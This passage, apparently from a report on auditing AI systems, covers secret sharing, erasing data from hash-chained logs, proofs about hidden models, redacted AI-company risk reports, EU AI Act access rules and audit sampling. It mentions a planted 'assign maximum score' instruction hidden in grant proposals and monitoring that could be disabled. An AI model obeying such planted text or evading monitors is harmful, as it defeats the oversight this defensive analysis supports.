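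In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several people so that only a group of them can use it. Suppose the key is 7. The agency draws a straight line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 5 at each step, so its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22. It keeps the first point, gives the second to the tribunal and gives the third to an ombudsman. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key at position 0. A line from any starting height can pass through a single point, so one holder alone can't tell what the key is. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single point doesn't rule out any key.

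The tribunal and the ombudsman can then open the claimant's file together even if the agency refuses to help, but neither can open any file alone. Whoever combines the shares has the key from then on, so the agency should give every claim its own key. That way, opening one file doesn't expose the other 39,999. With 32-byte shares, each holder would store about 1.3 megabytes a year. In some other methods, each holder performs part of the decryption and nobody ever assembles the key.

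Splitting the key mainly protects the copies the agency has placed with others. The agency itself can still read the data, because it needs the payslips to decide the claim. Any two holders can open a file improperly if they cooperate, so the holders shouldn't all answer to the same minister.

### Erasing data from a permanent log

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. One exception covers data needed for a legal claim, so the agency can keep the file while an appeal is possible. Eventually it will have to delete the payslips, and if they are in a hash chain, removing them breaks the chain.

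The usual solution is to keep only commitments in the permanent log and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. To erase a claimant's data, the agency destroys the encryption key for her file and the opening keys for her commitments. This makes the encrypted copies unreadable, including those on backup tapes that would be hard to find and edit. The chain still passes its checks because its fingerprints haven't changed.

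If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, at least two holders have to destroy theirs. They can't prove they kept no copy. Some security devices create a key, never release it in readable form, and log its destruction, but the reviewer then has to trust the device and its maker. Somebody might break the encryption decades later, so the agency should still delete the encrypted files wherever it can.

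Destroying a key too early destroys evidence, so the agency should wait until the appeal deadline has passed and record who ordered the destruction and when. A labelled tree like Crosby and Wallach's would let the agency prove that it removed only old records.

Lawyers disagree about whether the hash that remains is still personal data. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's group of data protection regulators classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with a code. Data protection law normally still covers pseudonymised data. The group warned that anyone who knows the range of possible inputs can hash them all and look for a match. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took a similar view of hashed data in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. The Board advised organisations to keep identifying data off the chain, and warned that those that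 hadn't planned for deletion might have to delete the whole chain.

Two European authorities support a more lenient view. The French regulator, CNIL, accepted in 2018 that destroying the original data and the opening key of a commitment comes close to erasure, even though the entry remains. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the person. Under this ruling, a witness that holds only the fingerprint of a whole log has a good argument that the fingerprint isn't personal data for it. The agency's argument is much weaker while it keeps the claimant's file.

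A practical test is whether anyone can still check a guess against the hash. A bare hash of a date of birth fails this test no matter how many files the agency deletes. Nobody could guess the contents of a payslip file, but the payroll company that issued it has an identical copy and could use it to find the matching hash. A commitment passes the test in both cases once every copy of its opening key is gone. A claim number and an exact time recorded beside the commitment might still identify the claimant, so the recorder should put those inside commitments too.

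### Testing a secret model or rule

A trusted execution environment lets a reviewer test a model she isn't allowed to see, a case where selective disclosure doesn't help much. Schnabl and colleagues used one to produce benchmark scores. For the benefits model, she could submit 1,000 pairs of made-up claims, each pair differing only in the claimant's address, and learn how many pairs received different decisions. The model's weights and the test claims both stay inside the environment. If the provider commits to the model and she commits to the test claims beforehand, neither can change theirs after seeing the results.

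The two sides have to agree on what the test program may release. Without limits, it might print the model's weights. If it releases only a total, the reviewer can't see which pairs went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to return the decision for each of her own questions, though with enough questions she could begin to imitate the model.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the hardware. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for language models, can show that the model an evaluator tested is the one the public is using. Help Net Security reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A checker downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof for each request. But the provider sees the reviewer's questions, so reusing them isn't safe.

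According to Infobae, a FlashProve proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights. The guarantee also depends on the paper, the formal proof and the running code all describing the same protocol. Anthropic doesn't promise that they do, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

### A grant evaluation with a secret rubric

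Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, combines several of these methods for a public agency that funds research. A language model scores each proposal against a rubric, the agency's list of criteria, and a human panel then makes the decision. The agency keeps the rubric secret because applicants who knew it could write to please the model. The design works like this:

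1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a public log.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the file. It then strips out comments, metadata and hidden text, where an applicant could have planted an instruction such as "assign maximum score". It hashes the cleaned text and writes a report of anything suspicious.
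3. A trusted execution environment loads the model and the rubric, and the hardware signs a measurement of both.
4. The program inside checks the cleaned text against its hash and runs the model. It signs a bundle containing the hashes, the measurement, an outside timestamp and the model's output.
5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that only accepts additions, and gives it to the panel with the original proposal. The panel records its own decision separately.

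| Item | What an applicant with the bundle can check | What stays hidden from her |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | That the agency logged the same file she submitted | The text after cleaning |
| The model | That it matches the approved list | The weights |
| The rubric and prompt | That they match the approved list | Their wording |
| The evaluation | That nobody changed it after signing | The model's intermediate reasoning |
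| The time | That an outside authority stamped the bundle before the dispute | Nothing |

In Bicakci's design, the agency sends the bundle to an auditor or appeal board, so the applicant can make these checks herself only if she gets a copy. The agency might hesitate to give her one because the output includes hints to the panel about what to look at.

The weakest part is the cleaning, which happens outside the protected environment. The agency's software could drop a paragraph from the proposal, and the model would then score the incomplete text with the signature still valid. An auditor can catch this by cleaning the original file again with the same program and comparing the hashes. If the agency published the program so that applicants could run this check themselves, dishonest applicants would also learn which tricks it misses.

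The public list has the same weakness as a bare hash of a date of birth. Suppose an old rubric leaks, and the agency has since changed only the weights of its three criteria, which are whole percentages that add up to 100. There are 5,151 possible combinations, so an applicant could hash the rubric with each one and see which hash is on the list. The agency can prevent this by publishing a commitment to the rubric instead of a hash.

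Bicakci acknowledges that an agency has a conflict of interest when it maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to maintain the list. Like any attestation, the bundle also can't show that the rubric is good. Applicants can't argue against criteria they have never read, so someone else has to read the rubric on their behalf.

The paper presents a design but no measurements of a working system. In April, Bicakci considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow for language models of this size. FlashProve has since made them feasible for short texts, but it can handle only a page or two of a grant proposal.

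The benefits agency could use this design for its fraud checks, which it has good reason to keep secret. It would have no such reason to hide the income limit or the rule for counting bonuses, which claimants need to know to appeal.

### Reading rooms and vetted reviewers

Cryptographic methods work best when the reviewer knows in advance what she wants to check. An investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong has to read through much of the evidence, so organisations instead restrict who may read it and where.

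In the New York Times case, lawyers and experts for the publishers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data on one of the machines, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, and blamed the loss on a settings change that the publishers had requested. A reading room keeps documents from leaking, but the host also controls the reviewer's work. The reviewer should agree with the host beforehand on how she can take her notes away and who can see them.

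AI companies have begun to give a few outsiders much wider access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions with supporting evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

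Under these terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Reuters also reports that experts doubt the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. An agency that picked its own reviewer would raise the same doubt, which it could address by letting the tribunal choose.

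### Redactions that change the conclusion

METR includes a redaction statement in its reviews so that readers know that material was removed and whether the removal matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Only someone who has seen the redacted material can make this statement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version.

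In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It acknowledged in the public version that its monitoring didn't cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and training data, from which future models might learn them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the withheld examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

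Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. A reader of the public version could have agreed with Anthropic for the wrong reason, and might have kept agreeing after the models became more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues state in that review that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and made no redactions. This applies only to the review, and the risk report available to the public for comparison still had passages missing.

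Removing a single qualification can also mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

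METR could publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table shows readers how much of the argument is missing and lets them ask for a particular part, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

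A company could strengthen these statements with almost no extra work by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each passage it removes. If a court or a second reviewer later received the passage, they could confirm that it was the same text the first reviewer had read.

### Secrecy against disclosure

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR.

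*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail to copy them. She accepts some redaction, noting that METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

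Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different material. Publishing the details of an unfixed hole in a monitoring system helps attackers immediately and tells most readers little beyond the fact that the hole exists. An estimate of how fast research is going helps attackers much less, and people need it to judge the company's conclusion. The company under review also benefits from hiding its mistakes, so it shouldn't have the final say on what is too dangerous to publish.

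The benefits agency faces the same choice on a smaller scale. An unlawful fraud rule could go unnoticed for years if the agency keeps its rules secret, but some people will avoid detection if it publishes them. Publishing every disputed file would reveal errors quickly, but it would also make claimants' private information public.

| Conflict | What the techniques can do | What people still have to decide |
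|---|---|---|
| The tribunal needs three fields and the record has more | Separate commitments remove most of the conflict | Which fields are relevant |
| The agency has to erase data and keep its log intact | Destroying keys removes most of it, subject to the legal dispute over hashes | How long to keep evidence for a possible appeal |
| The provider hides its weights and the reviewer asks which model ran | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof removes it | Who may test the model, and how often |
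| The agency hides a rule and the claimant wants to contest it | A proof shows only that the agency followed the rule | Whether the agency may use a rule that the claimant can't read |
| A published weakness helps attackers and a hidden one misleads the public | A commitment fixes the text until its release | Who reads it in the meantime, and when everyone else can |

The last of these conflicts becomes easier to resolve over time. A description of a hole in a company's monitoring is far less useful to an attacker once the hole is fixed, so the company can set a release date when it redacts the description. Fraud rules rarely become safe to release, because agencies tend to keep using them. An independent person with the power to strike down unlawful rules therefore has to read them while they are still secret.

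## What law and audit agreements entitle a reviewer to see

A reviewer can read the agency's log, or its secret fraud rules, only if the agency agrees or a law makes the agency hand them over. In the European Union, the main such law is the AI Act, which imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives public benefits, so the duties will cover the agency's agent.

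The Act calls the operator a "deployer". The "provider" is whoever develops the complete system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. If the agency built its agent on a commercial model, it would be both. The company that developed the model would count only as a supplier for these duties.

### What the AI Act requires of a log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people notice new risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

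There is no such list for benefits systems. The agency could probably comply with a log that recorded each decision but left out the agent's standing instructions and the text of the payslips. The logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 lets organisations choose which events to log, so it wouldn't settle what the agency's log must contain.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same rule for deployers. If the agent refuses the claim on 12 March, the minimum ends on 12 September. The agency would find it hard to argue that six months suits decisions that people can contest for longer, but the Act gives no other figure for logs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on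 AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. A reviewer may therefore be able to read the system's design documents years after the agency has deleted its record of the claimant's case.

Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the model supplier's own records of the agent's requests would normally fall outside this duty. But the agency, as the system's provider, must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The agency should use the agreement to make the supplier keep these records until the deadline for appeals has passed.

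None of these articles requires a log to be tamper-evident or a copy to be held independently. The closest is Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. That covers intruders but not the agency's own administrator. A log that the agency can edit could satisfy the Act, so an agency that wants a tribunal to trust its log has to go beyond the Act and add the hash chain and the outside witness.

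The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. For a benefits refusal, the Act doesn't require a record of what the caseworker saw on her screen or how long she looked at it. Article 14 does require the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them.

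### When these duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, such as the benefits agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

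The rules apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched its agent in 2026 and left its design unchanged might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep a log until August 2030. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't specify the threshold.

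### What the authorities can demand

Each member state has a market surveillance authority that enforces the Act. If the authority gives reasons, it can make a provider hand over the documents that show compliance and any logs under the provider's control. Article 74 also gives it full access to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system, as far as it needs them. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient.

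After a serious incident, which can include a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the Act requires the provider to investigate. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that protect evidence from the party under review.

The European Union's 2026 regulation strengthened the powers of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office is now the only supervisor of most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order access to a system, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to judge compliance, which would stop the company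 from deleting logs after six months. A company that defies a formal order faces daily penalties.

The AI Office would have no direct power over the benefits agency unless the agency belonged to the same group as the provider. If a model company had sold the agency a complete agent, the Office would supervise the company and the national authority would supervise the agency. An investigation into a missing log entry could need both the Office and the national authority.

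Under the amended Article 77, other public bodies can get evidence through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that suspects the agent treats people with foreign addresses worse can ask the authority for documentation, and the authority must obtain it from the provider or the deployer where necessary. The equality body can still ask the agency directly if another law gives it that power. But Article 77 covers only material created or maintained under the Act, so the equality body can't use it to get a record that the Act never required.

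Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code. An authority could therefore read the agency's log and conclude that the agent never received the payslips, yet be unable to give the claimant a copy of the log. In AI Office cases, the company under investigation has a right to see the Office's file, with exceptions for confidential material, but the regulation gives the complainant no matching right.

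### What the claimant can demand

The AI Act will also give the claimant some rights. The agency must tell her that it is using a high-risk system on her case, and Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She probably can't rely on either right before December 2027, because both depend on the system being classified as high-risk and the postponement also covers the classification rules.

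The GDPR already entitles the claimant to a copy of her personal data. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why somebody consulted their data, though not usually which employee did it. By the same reasoning, she could ask the agency when its agent opened her payslips. If the agency answered from the storage service's log, she would have useful evidence without seeing anyone else's records.

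For automated decisions, the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result.

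The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. One acceptable approach might be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Member states can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. The claimant can therefore have an independent body read a secret rule, even if she never reads it herself.

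The judgment doesn't entitle her to the model or the full log, and the explanation is still the agency's own account. But an explanation of how different data would have changed the decision is easier to check than most. If the agency says it would have granted the claim had her income been 150 lower, the tribunal can replay the case with that figure.

The right to an explanation also depends on the decision being automated. If a caseworker read the file and decided the claim herself, the agency could refuse on this ground to explain the model's logic. That argument is weaker if she merely approved the agent's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score.

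### Secret scores in Houston

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they take away certain interests, such as a protected job. In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered how this requirement applied to a formula that the software company SAS kept secret. Houston's school district used the formula to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. The district didn't check the scores or hire anyone else to check them, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them.

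The judge noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting one score was also difficult because it could change other teachers' scores. He let the claim about unfair procedure go to trial but dismissed the teachers' other claims. The district settled that October and agreed not to fire teachers based on such scores while those scores remained unverifiable.

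SAS didn't have to publish its formula. The judge thought the right remedy for an unfair secret method was to stop the district from using it. Stopping its use may help a claimant more than seeing the source code, which few people could interpret. But the settlement binds only the district, and the constitutional rule doesn't cover private employers or insurers. People already receiving welfare benefits have had similar protection since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, but it is less certain whether someone whose first application fails is protected.

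### When a court assumes that the computer was right

When a party offers a log as evidence in an English criminal court, the court presumes that the computer that produced it was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, the party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical.

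The presumption is hard on defendants because the other side usually holds the evidence of a fault. In the Post Office scandal, for example, British courts between 1999 and 2015 convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The main evidence was often a shortfall reported by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Many of the accused said they had taken nothing and the system must be wrong, but they had no access to the records that could have proved it.

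In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults capable of causing such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions, but the Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office mainly for failing to investigate the shortfalls and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Fujitsu held a more detailed record of what had happened in each branch, but the Post Office often didn't obtain it. The presumption made those failures harder to expose, because a defendant without evidence of a fault couldn't easily contest Horizon's reliability.

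The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested treating evidence from complex software differently from routine material such as digital photographs and breath-test readings. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025.

A benefits tribunal has more freedom than a criminal court in how it treats evidence, but it could make the same mistake. If it assumed that the agency's log was correct, the claimant would have to find a fault in a system she can't inspect. Her best chance may be to request the storage service's records, because a mismatch between them and the log would give the tribunal a specific reason to doubt the log.

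In American federal courts, a party offering a computer's output generally has to show that the process behind it produces accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a witness, and a party can authenticate a copy of a file by its hash.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output that resembles an expert's opinion when no expert testifies about it. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

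The rule would probably cover a model's conclusion that a claimant had hidden income, but not a log entry that gives the time of a download. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It would still need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it. Under the usual timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027.

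### Four levels of audit

An audit agreement can give a reviewer more access than any of these laws, if the company is willing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take from the company on trust.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can establish for itself | What it still has to assume |
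|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A test interface to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | How those versions behaved in its tests | That the company's statements about everything else are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, internal safety records, some of the model's internals, and staff interviews | That the company's own tests give the results it reported, and that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
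| AAL-3, high | All models, systems and relevant staff, with monitoring over several years | That no training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout, attested hardware and unannounced inspections | Whether the company kept to an agreement, even if it tried to cheat | That nobody has found a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography |

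At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of tests. At AAL-2, it could also report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own procedure before a particular release. AAL-2 is considerably better because a careless company, or one that published only its best results, would have trouble passing, but neither level is likely to expose a company determined to deceive the auditor.

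Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The benefits agency could already use many of the AAL-4 methods on a single gateway. Applying them to every chip, training run and employee of a large AI company is a much bigger job, and the auditors would also have to destroy some hardware to check it for tampering.

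Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of such models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

These audits concern a company's safety and security, so even a very good one wouldn't show why the agent refused the claimant's claim. An AAL-2 audit could still help her reviewer by confirming which model the provider was serving. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a system's instructions, tools or filters can make an audit misleading even if the model stays the same. If the agency rewrote its rule for counting bonuses in April, a clean audit from January would be little help in reviewing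 a refusal in May. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the United States government that they would hire auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary text with four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

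Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House announced after a meeting with the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance.

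Under these commitments, each company must have an auditor but need not give it any particular access. Crowell & Moring's summary describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly. It mentions no right to see logs, model weights or unredacted documents, and no duty to publish the findings. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline and give it less access than AAL-1 requires, or far more.

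MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested in a television interview in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. His suggestion gives nobody a right of access. State law may matter more. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

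### Who can obtain what

| Reviewer | Legal right | Evidence obtainable | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant in the EU | Access and explanation under the GDPR, and later an explanation under the AI Act | Her own data, the times when somebody consulted them, and an account of how the system used them | The agency writes the account, and she doesn't get the model or the full log |
| National market surveillance authority | Articles 21 and 74 of the AI Act | Logs under the provider's control, documentation, training data and sometimes source code | The provider may have edited the logs, and the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
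| AI Office | Articles 75 and 75a | Systems, records, premises and staff explanations, with orders to preserve data | It has no direct power over most deployers, including the benefits agency |
| Equality body | Article 77 | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority | It gets only what somebody created or kept under the Act |
| Teacher or benefit recipient in the US | Fair procedure under the Constitution | Enough information to contest the decision, or an end to the use of a score that nobody can check | It covers public bodies only, and the Houston case settled before trial |
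| Defendant in an English criminal trial | Disclosure by the prosecution | Records of known faults, if the prosecution has obtained them | The court presumes that the computer worked until somebody produces evidence of a fault |
| Party facing machine output in a US federal court | The rules of evidence | Proof that the process gives accurate results | The stricter test in Rule 707 is only a proposal |
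| Auditor hired by an AI company | A contract | Anything from a test interface to several years of monitoring | The company has to agree to the terms, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible |
| External auditor under the White House accord | A voluntary promise by the company | Whatever the company chooses to provide | The promise secures no specific access and no publication |

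## Carrying out a review: comparing records that different parties hold

Suppose the tribunal has used its legal powers to collect evidence for the claimant's appeal. Its reviewer now has the agent's log from the agency, a list of downloads from the storage service, a payment history from the bank, and a statement from the provider about which model it served in March. The four parties kept these records for their own purposes, and the records may not agree. Most of the review consists of comparing them, and she should work in this order:

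1. Fix the questions. Before she reads anything, she writes down what she has to find out, such as "Did the agent receive all three payslips before it refused the claim?" Otherwise she may drift towards whatever the agency's log happens to answer well.
2. Preserve the records. She asks every party to stop deleting, takes copies, hashes them, and notes who supplied each one and when.
3. Rank the sources by who could have altered them. This depends on where the recorder sits and on whether an outside witness holds the log's fingerprint. For the question of whether a payment went out, the bank's history ranks above the agency's log.
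4. Match the counts. If the storage service lists 78 downloads by the agent on the day of the refusal and the log has 77, she knows about a gap before she has opened a single file.
5. Trace a sample in both directions. Like a financial auditor, she goes from log entries to their effects in other systems, and from those effects back to the log.
6. Read the system's own account last. By then she has facts to compare it with. If she started with a fluent summary, it could influence which records she looked for.
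7. Report what remains on trust. For each finding, she names the record behind it and the parties that could have falsified that record.

### Finding the records before they disappear

Records need to be preserved quickly because the parties delete them on different schedules. The agency may keep its log for only six months, the storage service may keep its own for less time, and the provider may retire the model.

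A party may also be wrong about which records it holds. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Their side asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded about the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have them. Years later, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the car's Autopilot computer and found the data, along with traces showing that the car had sent them to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then located the data on its own servers. A lawyer for the company called its handling of the data clumsy and denied that it had hidden anything.

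The plaintiffs succeeded because they had a copy of the original equipment and one machine had recorded sending a file to another. The benefits reviewer should therefore ask for records of transfers as well as the files. If the agency says it has lost the agent's input for March, a backup log may show that a copy went to an outside archive.

### How many decisions to check

The reviewer can't trace all 40,000 of the agency's decisions, so she picks some at random. If a share p of the decisions have altered records, the chance that n random picks include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so she has a 95% chance of picking at least one decision with an altered record.

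| Altered records among 40,000 decisions | Share | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 400 | 1% | 299 |
| 40 | 0.1% | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 0.0025% | 38,000 |

The last two rows take into account that the reviewer never checks the same decision twice. The bottom row shows why a sample can't help a claimant who suspects that somebody altered only her record. The reviewer has to trace that case directly and use the sample to judge the agency's records in general.

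A clean sample also doesn't rule out altered records. If 3% of the records were altered, 100 random checks would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. After 100 clean checks, the reviewer can't exclude a rate of about 3%, which would be 1,200 decisions a year. As a rule of thumb, the reviewer can't exclude a rate of about 3/n after n clean checks.

These numbers hold only if she would recognise an altered record when she saw it. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, panels that had only the agent's record noticed 37% of the alterations. At that rate, 299 checks would give her a 67% chance of catching at least one alteration, and she would need 809 for a 95% chance. Comparing each record with a second one exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and at that rate she would need only 308 checks for a 95% chance. A second record would help her more than doubling the sample would. She can also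 estimate her own detection rate by having a colleague plant 20 alterations in copies of the log and counting how many she finds.

She should choose the sample herself, and only after a witness has stored the log's fingerprint, because the agency could otherwise correct the chosen records before handing them over. Sampling the kinds of decisions the agency has a motive to alter also helps. Suppose that 8,000 of the decisions are refusals and that all 400 altered records are among them. The rate among refusals is then 5%, and checking 59 refusals is about as likely to turn up an altered record as checking 299 decisions sampled from the whole log.

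### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face
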